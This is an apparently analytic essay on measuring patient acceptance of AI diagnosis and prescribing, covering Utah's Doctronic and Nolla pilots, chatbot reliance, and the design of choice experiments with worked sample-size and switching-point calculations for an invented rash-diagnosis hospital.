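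The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to tell patients in this pilot that they are dealing with AI before discussing the renewal. Patients must acknowledge this, and they can ask for a doctor's review at any point.

But in October 2026, a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy, according to *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Origo. So patients who used the service accepted an AI whose recommendations a doctor checks, though it is unclear how many knew about the check. The agreement's list of what the company must disclose doesn't include whether a doctor will look at the renewal, although the general notice about the programme may mention it.

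The published results measure doctors' agreement with the AI, not patients' acceptance of it. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases in the first five months, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of these recommendations. The system passed the other 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, who considered it overcautious in 31 per cent of them. Of all cases, about 6 per cent (0.72 × 0.09) were ones where the AI recommended renewal but the doctor wanted more information first, and about 9 per cent (0.28 × 0.31) were ones where the doctor found the AI too cautious.

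Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that either the first or a second doctor found 97 per cent of recommendations appropriate. The second doctor reviewed a case only when the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The 91 per cent figure is better, though it comes from Doctronic's own doctors. The state has started an independent review.

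A better measure of acceptance is how often patients ask for a doctor. Under the agreement, this rate becomes a benchmark only from the second phase, when doctors will review renewals after patients have received them. The rate may well rise then, because until that phase patients who know that a doctor checks everything have little reason to ask for one.

Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use is "off the charts", but gave no number. Patients who came back were evidently not deterred, but many take several medicines and need several renewals. Data on repeat use also leave out people who read the notice about AI and went to their own doctor instead. To estimate the refusal rate, the company would have to count the people who reach that notice and those who continue.

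A second company, Nolla Health, began offering new prescriptions for acne in October 2026. Patients scan their faces with an app, and its AI chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Both pilots remove the doctor's check in stages.

| Doctor's check | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, acne prescriptions |
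|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards, for every prescription | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Afterwards, for a sample | 5 to 10% each month | At least 10% each month |

Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic's first threshold is 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which might explain why the pilot stayed in its first phase for so long.

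The acne pilot resembles the rash reader example, but its number of users will be hard to interpret. The app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50, while a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. Patients who can't afford a dermatologist may use the app without being comfortable with it. Each prescription will also carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. Some patients may think this means a clinician has checked the prescription, so researchers should ask patients whether they believe that.

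Utah approved two more pilots at the same time, one for refills and one for exercise plans to treat pelvic floor problems (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). The state has also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). The evaluators could add a great deal by publishing how many patients in each phase decline the AI, ask for a doctor or give up halfway.

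### Chatbots with no clinician in between

People who ask a chatbot about their health usually know that they are using AI, and they get the answer without going through a clinician. Doctronic also runs a free, anonymous health chatbot. In its proposal to Utah, the company claims that, by its own count, the chatbot has had more than 14 million chats since September 2023 and has tens of thousands of users a day. One person can have many chats, but the figures still show that many people are willing to ask an AI about their health. They don't show how many accept its advice, since someone who asks about a rash may ignore the answer or take it to her doctor.

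In the Ohio State University poll of January 2026, about half of American adults said they had made important health decisions using AI without a medical professional. This is closer to a measure of reliance, but it doesn't show how often chatbot users go on to see a professional, because someone who skipped the doctor once and went ten other times counts the same as someone who never goes. Some may also have relied on AI because they had no doctor or could not afford one.

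Heavy use is not reassuring on its own, because people may not be able to tell good advice from bad. Participants in the MIT Media Lab experiment couldn't tell a language model's answers from a doctor's, and they trusted AI advice too much when its accuracy was low. Explanations may make this worse, as they did for lay people in the skin disease experiments that Lack and colleagues describe. Clinicians also follow wrong advice, but a patient at home has less knowledge to question it with.

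Over-trust also makes acceptance harder to interpret. Suppose a woman follows a chatbot's advice about her rash because she thinks it is right 99 times in 100, when it is right only 80 times. She might want a doctor's check if she knew the true figure. Researchers could show a random half of users the chatbot's measured error rate and compare how many in each half then see a doctor. This experiment raises few ethical problems, because everyone can still use the chatbot and the extra information is true. Researchers should give the other half the error rate when the study ends.

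In experiments with deliberately wrong advice, participants should judge invented patients and learn the correct answers afterwards, since someone with a real rash might act on what she reads. But researchers then measure what people would do about somebody else's illness. To study real decisions, they could ask users for permission to read their conversations, then ask them two weeks later whether they followed the advice and whether they saw a professional. People who give this permission may be more cautious than other users.

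### Offering a safeguard at random

A clinic could offer every patient with a rash a choice between an AI diagnosis today and an ordinary appointment with a dermatologist. It would tell a random half that a dermatologist will also check the AI's diagnosis within a day. Suppose 60 per cent of patients who aren't told of a check choose the AI, compared with 75 per cent of those who are. If the check deters nobody from choosing the AI, 60 per cent of patients accept the AI without it, 15 per cent accept the AI only with it, and 25 per cent prefer the appointment either way. The experiment would use real choices to estimate the sizes of groups that surveys often merge.

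Patients who object to AI may refuse to join such a study, which would make acceptance look higher than it is. Researchers should count the people who decline, ask them why if they are willing to say, and record what care they choose if they consent to that. If researchers randomised weeks instead of patients, they would not have to describe both versions to everyone. But patients would still have to know that an AI makes the diagnosis, and an ethics committee would have to approve any change to the usual consent.

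The main ethical constraint is keeping patients safe in the group without the check. Researchers can have a specialist look at every image in the background, as Wolf and colleagues did, but patients who know this already have the safeguard, and hiding it from them means they choose under a false impression. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone that the study team will review the images for safety within two weeks, and to randomise only the offer of a check within a day. This measures the value of adding a fast check to a slow one, which is probably smaller than the value of having any check.

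Utah could run a similar experiment when Doctronic moves to its second phase. For a few months, the state would randomly assign new patients to a doctor's review either before or after the medicine goes out, and tell them which they were getting. Comparing the two phases would be less reliable, because later patients may differ from the first ones and the list of drugs may change. The state should run the experiment only if the first phase shows that review afterwards is safe.

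### Charging waiting time or money

In a real clinic, researchers could let patients choose between receiving the AI's diagnosis alone immediately and waiting for a dermatologist to check it, with the wait randomly set at one, three or seven days. If 50 per cent of patients choose the check when it takes a day but only 10 per cent when it takes a week, most of those who want a check would not wait a week for it.

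Existing estimates can help in choosing the waiting times, but their units need checking. Zhang and colleagues report that the women surveyed by Pearce and colleagues would wait 0.7 minutes for each percentage point of accuracy. But in the Pearce survey, a day of waiting lowered utility by about 0.03 (0.300 / 10) and a percentage point of accuracy raised it by 0.022, so the figure should be about 0.7 days.

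It would be wrong to make a patient with a possible melanoma wait a week for the sake of an experiment. Researchers would have to exclude urgent cases, and they can't rely on the AI alone to find them, because it may miss some. They should also vary waiting times only by shortening them. If the usual wait for a dermatologist's check is seven days, a lottery for faster checks would vary the wait without making anyone wait longer than usual.

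Charging for a safeguard raises a different problem, because it excludes people who can't afford it. Doctronic's chatbot already offers users a video visit with a doctor for $39. The company could record how many people book at that price and how many book when randomly chosen users get vouchers that lower it to $20 or to nothing. Nobody would pay more than usual. The results would still partly reflect income, so researchers should compare people with similar incomes and treat bookings of the free visit as the best measure of how many want a doctor at all.

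### Following the same people from survey to clinic

To test whether surveys predict behaviour, which none of these experiments does by itself, researchers have to survey people and then observe the same people when they receive a real offer. A dermatology clinic could send a choice experiment to patients who have booked an appointment and, some weeks later, offer them the rash reader with the same accuracy, safeguards and waiting times as one of the survey options. The researchers would record each person's predicted choice before the offer, then fill in a table like the one for the invented vaccine.

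Such studies would need many patients to show how well a survey predicts refusal. If 4 per cent refuse the real offer, a study of 1,000 patients has only 40 refusals. If the survey predicted half of those, that estimate of 50 per cent could be off by about 15 percentage points either way. Clinics where more patients are likely to refuse, perhaps because many are older or seriously ill, would give more information for the same effort.

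The survey might also change what people do later. Someone who just spent 15 minutes thinking about AI errors may be more cautious in the clinic, or may stick to her earlier answer to be consistent. Researchers can measure this effect by making the real offer to a random group that did not receive the survey. If 80 per cent of that group and 70 per cent of the surveyed group accept the AI, the survey probably lowered acceptance.

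Linking patients' survey answers to their medical records requires their consent, and patients who distrust AI may be less willing to give it. Clinic staff should not see the answers, because a doctor who knows that a patient said she would accept AI might not mention the alternative. Patients must also be free to choose differently from their survey answers without explaining why.

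## Putting a complete study together, with worked numbers

Suppose a hospital has an AI system that diagnoses rashes from photographs, and a dermatologist checks every diagnosis. The managers would like to stop the checks if a better system becomes available. They want to know how much more accurate an AI without clinician review would have to be before patients chose it over one with review, and whether the answer differs between mild and severe illness. The hospital, the study and its results are invented, but the published works cited here are real.

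### Choosing what respondents see

*A Reporting Checklist for Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Ride, Goranitis and colleagues, 2024) lists 26 items that a paper about a choice experiment should report. The first item on the checklist, which is called DIRECT, is the real decision that the experiment imitates. In this study, that decision is a patient's choice between two services at the same hospital, so respondents imagine sending in a photograph of a red, scaly patch on their forearm. A random half read that a wrong diagnosis would mean several more weeks of itching. The other half read that the patch could be an early skin cancer, which would keep growing after a wrong diagnosis. Each respondent reads only one version, because people who see both may react to the contrast between them.

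| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Correct final diagnoses per 100 patients | 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 |
| Clinician review | A dermatologist checks the diagnosis and can change it; nobody checks it |
| Explanation | The features of the rash that led to the diagnosis; none |
| Time until the result | Same day; 3 days; 7 days |

Respondents also read that dermatologists working alone are right 85 times in 100. The accuracy levels therefore range from clearly worse than a doctor to clearly better, unlike those in the Danish and Singaporean studies.

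The accuracy figure has to describe the final diagnosis, after any check. If it described only the AI, a respondent might assume that the dermatologist raises the number of correct diagnoses from 85 to 90, and the study would count the respondent's wish for accuracy as a wish for review. With the final accuracy held fixed, the study measures how much patients value review beyond the errors it corrects. They may value it because they want a person to answer for the decision. The time until the result also varies independently of review, because respondents would otherwise assume that an unchecked result comes sooner.

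In each of ten tasks, respondents choose between two systems and "neither", which means waiting six weeks for an ordinary appointment. Those who choose "neither" also say which system they would pick if they had to. *Exploring Relative Preferences for HIV Service Features Using Discrete Choice Experiments*, a review, reports that such an option is discouraged because it can affect the estimates. This study includes it because the managers need to know how many patients would refuse both systems.

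### Calculating the switching point

Suppose that for the mild illness, review adds 0.60 to a system's utility and each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.08. An unchecked AI that is *d* points more accurate than a checked one gains 0.08 × *d* and loses 0.60. The two are equally attractive when

*d* = 0.60 / 0.08 = 7.5 percentage points

For the severe illness, suppose review adds 1.00 and accuracy still adds 0.08 per point. The switching point is then 1.00 / 0.08 = 12.5 points. If the checked system is right 80 times in 100, a patient with average preferences would switch to an unchecked system that is right 88 times in 100 for the itchy rash, but would need one that is right 93 times in 100 for the possible cancer.

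Both coefficients are estimates, so the switching point needs a confidence interval. The usual approximation is the delta method, which combines the relative errors of the two coefficients. With standard errors of 0.06 for review and 0.008 for accuracy, and no covariance between them, the standard error of the switching point is

7.5 × √((0.06 / 0.60)² + (0.008 / 0.08)²) = 7.5 × 0.141 = 1.06

The 95 per cent interval is 7.5 ± 1.96 × 1.06, or about 5.4 to 9.6 points. In practice the two estimates usually do covary. A correlation of 0.5 between them would narrow the interval to between 6.0 and 9.0, and one of −0.5 would widen it to between 5.0 and 10.0. Statistical software reports the covariance, so researchers have no reason to leave it out.

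With the same standard errors, the interval for the severe illness is 9.6 to 15.4. The managers' second question is about the difference between the illnesses, which is 5 points, with an interval from about 1.5 to 8.5. The study therefore shows that patients want a larger advantage for the severe illness, but the interval is too wide to show whether it is slightly larger or twice as large.

Researchers should estimate the accuracy coefficient separately for each illness, because accuracy may also matter more when the illness is severe. If the coefficient were 0.08 per point for the mild illness and 0.14 for the severe one, the switching point for the severe illness would be 1.00 / 0.14 = 7.1 points. This is slightly lower than for the mild illness, even though patients valued review more when the illness was severe. Nussberger and colleagues found a similar pattern for explanations.

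Comparing groups by their switching points is also safer than comparing them by their review coefficients. If one group answers less consistently, all its coefficients shrink. A group with coefficients of 0.30 and 0.04 seems to care half as much about review as a group with 0.60 and 0.08, but both have a switching point of 7.5. Researchers call such differences in consistency "scale heterogeneity". Zhang and colleagues reviewed 28 experiments and found that only one examined it.

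A single switching point also requires each point of accuracy to add the same utility. Suppose the four steps from 75 to 95 add 0.60, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, for a total of 1.60 and still an average of 0.08 per point. A patient would then exchange a checked system that is right 75 times in 100 for an unchecked one that is right 80 times, an advantage of 5 points. But if the checked system is right 85 times, even an unchecked one that is right 95 times isn't quite good enough, because the last two steps add only 0.55. When the steps differ like this, the researchers should report a switching point for each starting level of accuracy.

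### How many patients still want review

The switching point of 7.5 describes a patient with average preferences. Suppose the value of review is normally distributed across patients, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A 10-point advantage in accuracy is worth 0.80, so a patient still prefers review if she values it at more than 0.80. That threshold is 0.20, or 0.4 standard deviations, above the average, so about 34 per cent of patients still prefer review. The table gives this share for other accuracy advantages, assuming the same standard deviation for both illnesses.

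| Accuracy advantage of the unchecked AI | Still prefer review, mild illness | Still prefer review, severe illness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 98% |
| 5 points | 66% | 88% |
| 10 points | 34% | 66% |
| 15 points | 12% | 34% |
| 20 points | 2% | 12% |

These shares are more useful to the managers than the average. If they looked only at the average, they might stop all the checks once an unchecked system was 10 points more accurate. If the hospital sees 12,000 patients with mild rashes a year, about 4,100 of them would still prefer a check. The hospital could offer checks only to those patients, which at five minutes each would take about 340 hours a year instead of 1,000. The managers can't judge from the average whether this is worth arranging. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the switching point would still be 7.5, but only 2 per cent of patients would want a check at a 10-point advantage.

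Some of the 4,100 would still come if the hospital offered no check. The "neither" answers show how many would rather wait six weeks for an appointment than accept an unchecked diagnosis.

The 34 per cent share is much less certain than the average. Even if the researchers knew the standard deviation exactly, the errors in the two coefficients would give an interval from about 21 to 50 per cent. A paper that reports the share without an interval makes it look far more precise than it is.

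The bell curve is also an assumption. Suppose instead that 70 per cent of patients value review at 0.3 and the other 30 per cent value it at 1.3. The average is still 0.60, and the standard deviation, 0.46, is almost unchanged. At a 10-point advantage in accuracy, 30 per cent want review, close to the 34 per cent in the table. But at 15 points, 30 per cent still want it, compared with 12 per cent under the bell curve, so the extra accuracy would not persuade anyone to go without review. The Australian mammography study found groups about as distinct as these. Researchers should therefore fit both a bell-curve model and a model with distinct groups, and report whether they give similar shares wanting review.

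Variation between people also affects how well an experiment predicts real choices. Zhang and colleagues cite a figure of 93 per cent correct predictions from *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* by de Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues. That figure is for three options per task and the most promising of the paper's models. De Bekker-Grob and colleagues conclude that choice experiments can predict choices if the analysis allows at least for differences in preferences and in scale. Of the 28 experiments on medical AI, 20 examined differences in preferences.

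### How many people to ask

The most common rule for the sample size appears in Orme (2019), *Sample Size Issues for Conjoint Analysis*. The number of respondents should be at least

500 × levels / (tasks × options)

where "levels" is the largest number of levels of any attribute and "options" leaves out "neither". For this study, that is 500 × 5 / (10 × 2) = 125. With 125 respondents, each level of accuracy appears about 500 times.

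To estimate interactions between attributes, such as whether review matters less when the system is more accurate, researchers replace "levels" in the rule with the largest product of the levels of any two attributes. Here that product is 5 × 3 = 15, for accuracy and time, so the minimum rises to 375. Orme worries that researchers use the rule to justify samples that are too small. He says that 500 was meant for people who can't afford more and that 1,000 is better, which would double both minimums. Half of the respondents read about each illness, so the minimum applies to each half separately.

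The rule doesn't depend on how large an effect the researchers hope to find. Assele, Meulders and Vandebroek (2023), in *Sample size selection for discrete choice experiments using design features*, tested it and several alternatives on 5,199 simulated designs. In 20 to 40 per cent of designs, depending on the method, the recommended sample had less than an 80 per cent chance of detecting the hardest-to-detect effect. The worst shortfalls occurred when that effect was small.

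Assele and colleagues also describe a more exact formula, which requires a guess at the coefficient and its standard error. Suppose a pilot with 100 people gives a standard error of 0.15 for review. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so the value for a single respondent would be 0.15 × √100 = 1.5. For a 90 per cent chance of detecting a coefficient *b* at the usual 5 per cent level, the study needs

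((1.96 + 1.28) × 1.5 / *b*)² respondents

The required sample is 66 people if *b* is 0.60, but about 590 if *b* is 0.20, which might be the size of an interaction. A sample of 125 would be ample for a *b* of 0.60 but far too small for 0.20.

The managers need to know how much patients value review, not only whether they do. To reach the standard error of 0.06 in the calculation above, the study needs (1.5 / 0.06)² = 625 people for each illness, or 1,250 in total. Halving the standard error would take four times as many people.

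Studies need more people to estimate results for subgroups, because each estimate uses only that subgroup's answers. If a tenth of the sample is over 75, only about 62 people over 75 read about the mild illness, and the interval for their switching point runs from roughly 1 to 14 points. Orme recommends at least 200 people in each group that researchers want to compare. Asking everyone more questions can partly make up for having fewer people. Orme reports that with 300 to 400 respondents, doubling the tasks reduces error about as much as doubling the sample. But researchers can't learn how other people over 75 would choose by asking the same 62 more questions.

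### Fixing the plan and checking that people understand

Before collecting data, the researchers should publish a plan that states the main analysis (here, the difference between the two switching points), the model, the subgroups and the rules for excluding answers. Otherwise they could test 20 subgroups and report the one that differs, even though about one in 20 will seem to differ by chance. Bracic and colleagues set a good example by registering their plan ten days before the survey opened. They also chose a sample large enough that half of it would be sufficient, because they intended to analyse men and women separately. They found no significant difference between men's and women's preferences, and with a sample that size, readers can be fairly confident that they didn't miss a large one.

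The pilot should also test whether people understand the accuracy figures. For example, respondents could work out how many of 200 patients would get a wrong diagnosis from a system that is right 85 times in 100. Those who don't answer 30 would see a picture of 100 patients with the 15 wrongly diagnosed ones coloured in, then try again. An extra task could offer a choice between two systems that differ only in accuracy, one right 95 times in 100 and the other 75. Anyone who picks the less accurate system has probably misread the task or stopped paying attention.

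Researchers should keep people who fail such a test in the main analysis, because people who struggle with numbers are patients too and may value a doctor's check more than others do. The report should also state whether the results change when these people are left out. In the *Supplementary material* to the checklist, Ride, Goranitis and colleagues quote a breast screening study that made this comparison for people who finished too quickly. Of its 502 participants, 24 per cent took less than the minimum of eight minutes. Leaving them out made no significant difference to the results, so its researchers kept them in.

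### Reaching people who are not online

Most recent choice experiments in health ran online, according to the review *The evolving landscape of discrete choice experiments in health*. Bracic and colleagues' sample was large, but it included only English-speaking adults with internet access. People without internet access may have had less contact with AI and may depend more on seeing a doctor. A larger online sample would still leave them out.

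The hospital's researchers could send interviewers with tablets to waiting rooms and post paper questionnaires to patients who have no email address. Interviews with 400 offline patients would provide 200 people for each illness, enough to estimate this group's switching point for the mild illness to within about 4 points. If a tenth of the hospital's patients are offline, the researchers would then give this group a tenth of the total weight when they calculate results for all patients.

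Suppose 60 per cent of offline patients still want review at a 10-point advantage, compared with 34 per cent of the others. The overall figure would rise only to 37 per cent, but a clinic where half of the patients are offline should plan for 47 per cent. People may also answer differently in an interview than they would on a screen, perhaps because they don't want to seem distrustful of the hospital. To measure this, the researchers should interview a random group of people who have internet access.

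### Adding a sample of clinicians

Dermatologists should complete the same tasks, with the same levels and the same two illnesses, but choose a system for a patient. They are harder to recruit than patients. The clinician samples in the review by Zhang and colleagues ranged from 39 to 362, with a median of 91. If 91 dermatologists answered about the mild illness, and their answers were as consistent as the patients', the study could reliably detect a difference between the two groups' switching points only if it was about 6 points or more. With 300, it could reliably detect a difference of about 4 points or more.

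Researchers can't justify a small sample just because the profession they are studying is small. *What influences emergency general surgeons' treatment preferences for patients requiring nutritional support?* calls a sample-size calculation unhelpful because Britain's National Health Service had only 4,889 general surgeons. But with the correction for small populations that Orme gives, the margin of error for a sample of 100 from 4,889 surgeons is only about 1 per cent smaller than for a sample of 100 from an unlimited population. The correction matters in much smaller groups. If a region had 100 dermatologists, researchers would have to ask 92 of them to estimate a percentage to within 3 points.

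*Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy* shows a more cautious approach. The common rule gave a minimum of 63 doctors, and the researchers applied that minimum to each of their three questionnaire versions, for a total of 189.

### Questions for judging a published study

Ride and colleagues developed DIRECT with 45 specialists in choice experiments, who rated how important it was to report each possible item. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the 27 papers on medical AI. On average, the papers reported 84 per cent of the items, but they often left out some important ones.

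| Item | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Which effects the design can estimate | 37% |
| What the researchers randomised | 52% |
| How well the model fits the choices | 56% |
| Whether the pilot changed the study | 63% |

Zhang and colleagues call the first item "design effects". In DIRECT, the term refers to whether the choice tasks allow researchers to estimate only each attribute's separate effect or also interactions and curved relationships. Survey statisticians use the same term for the loss of precision from clustering or weighting. If a paper reports no interaction between review and certification, a reader who doesn't know which effects the design could estimate can't tell whether the researchers tested for one.

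Missing information doesn't prove bad work, as Zhang and colleagues point out, since researchers may have randomised the order of the options without mentioning it. A paper could also report all 26 items and still describe a weak study, such as one that compared only systems that are right 94 or 95 times in 100. No validated tool exists for judging the quality of choice experiments in health, according to *Evidence mapping of preference elicitation for non-pharmaceutical interventions targeting respiratory viral transmission*, the plan for another review. Its researchers will use DIRECT as a stand-in but won't add the items up into a score, because a score would seem more precise than it is.

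These questions cover both reporting and quality:

- What did respondents have to give up for the safeguard, and did they see it in numbers?
- How accurate were the worst and best systems, and would a hospital or patient ever face that range?
- Could respondents refuse every system, and what would have happened to them if they did?
- Which interactions could the design estimate? If none, the study can't show that one safeguard replaces another.
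- Did the researchers randomise the order of tasks, options and attributes? If the reviewed system always came first, some people may have picked it for its position.
- What did the pilot test, and what did the researchers change afterwards?
- Does the paper report how many people want the safeguard, with an interval, or only an average?
- Who could not or would not take part?
- Did the researchers fix the main analysis before they saw the data?

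The survey by Bracic and colleagues does well on several of these. They randomised the order of the attributes for every pair of visits, registered their plan and reported the study with DIRECT. But they described performance only in words such as "better than a specialist", so nobody can calculate from their results how many percentage points of accuracy a clinician's presence is worth.
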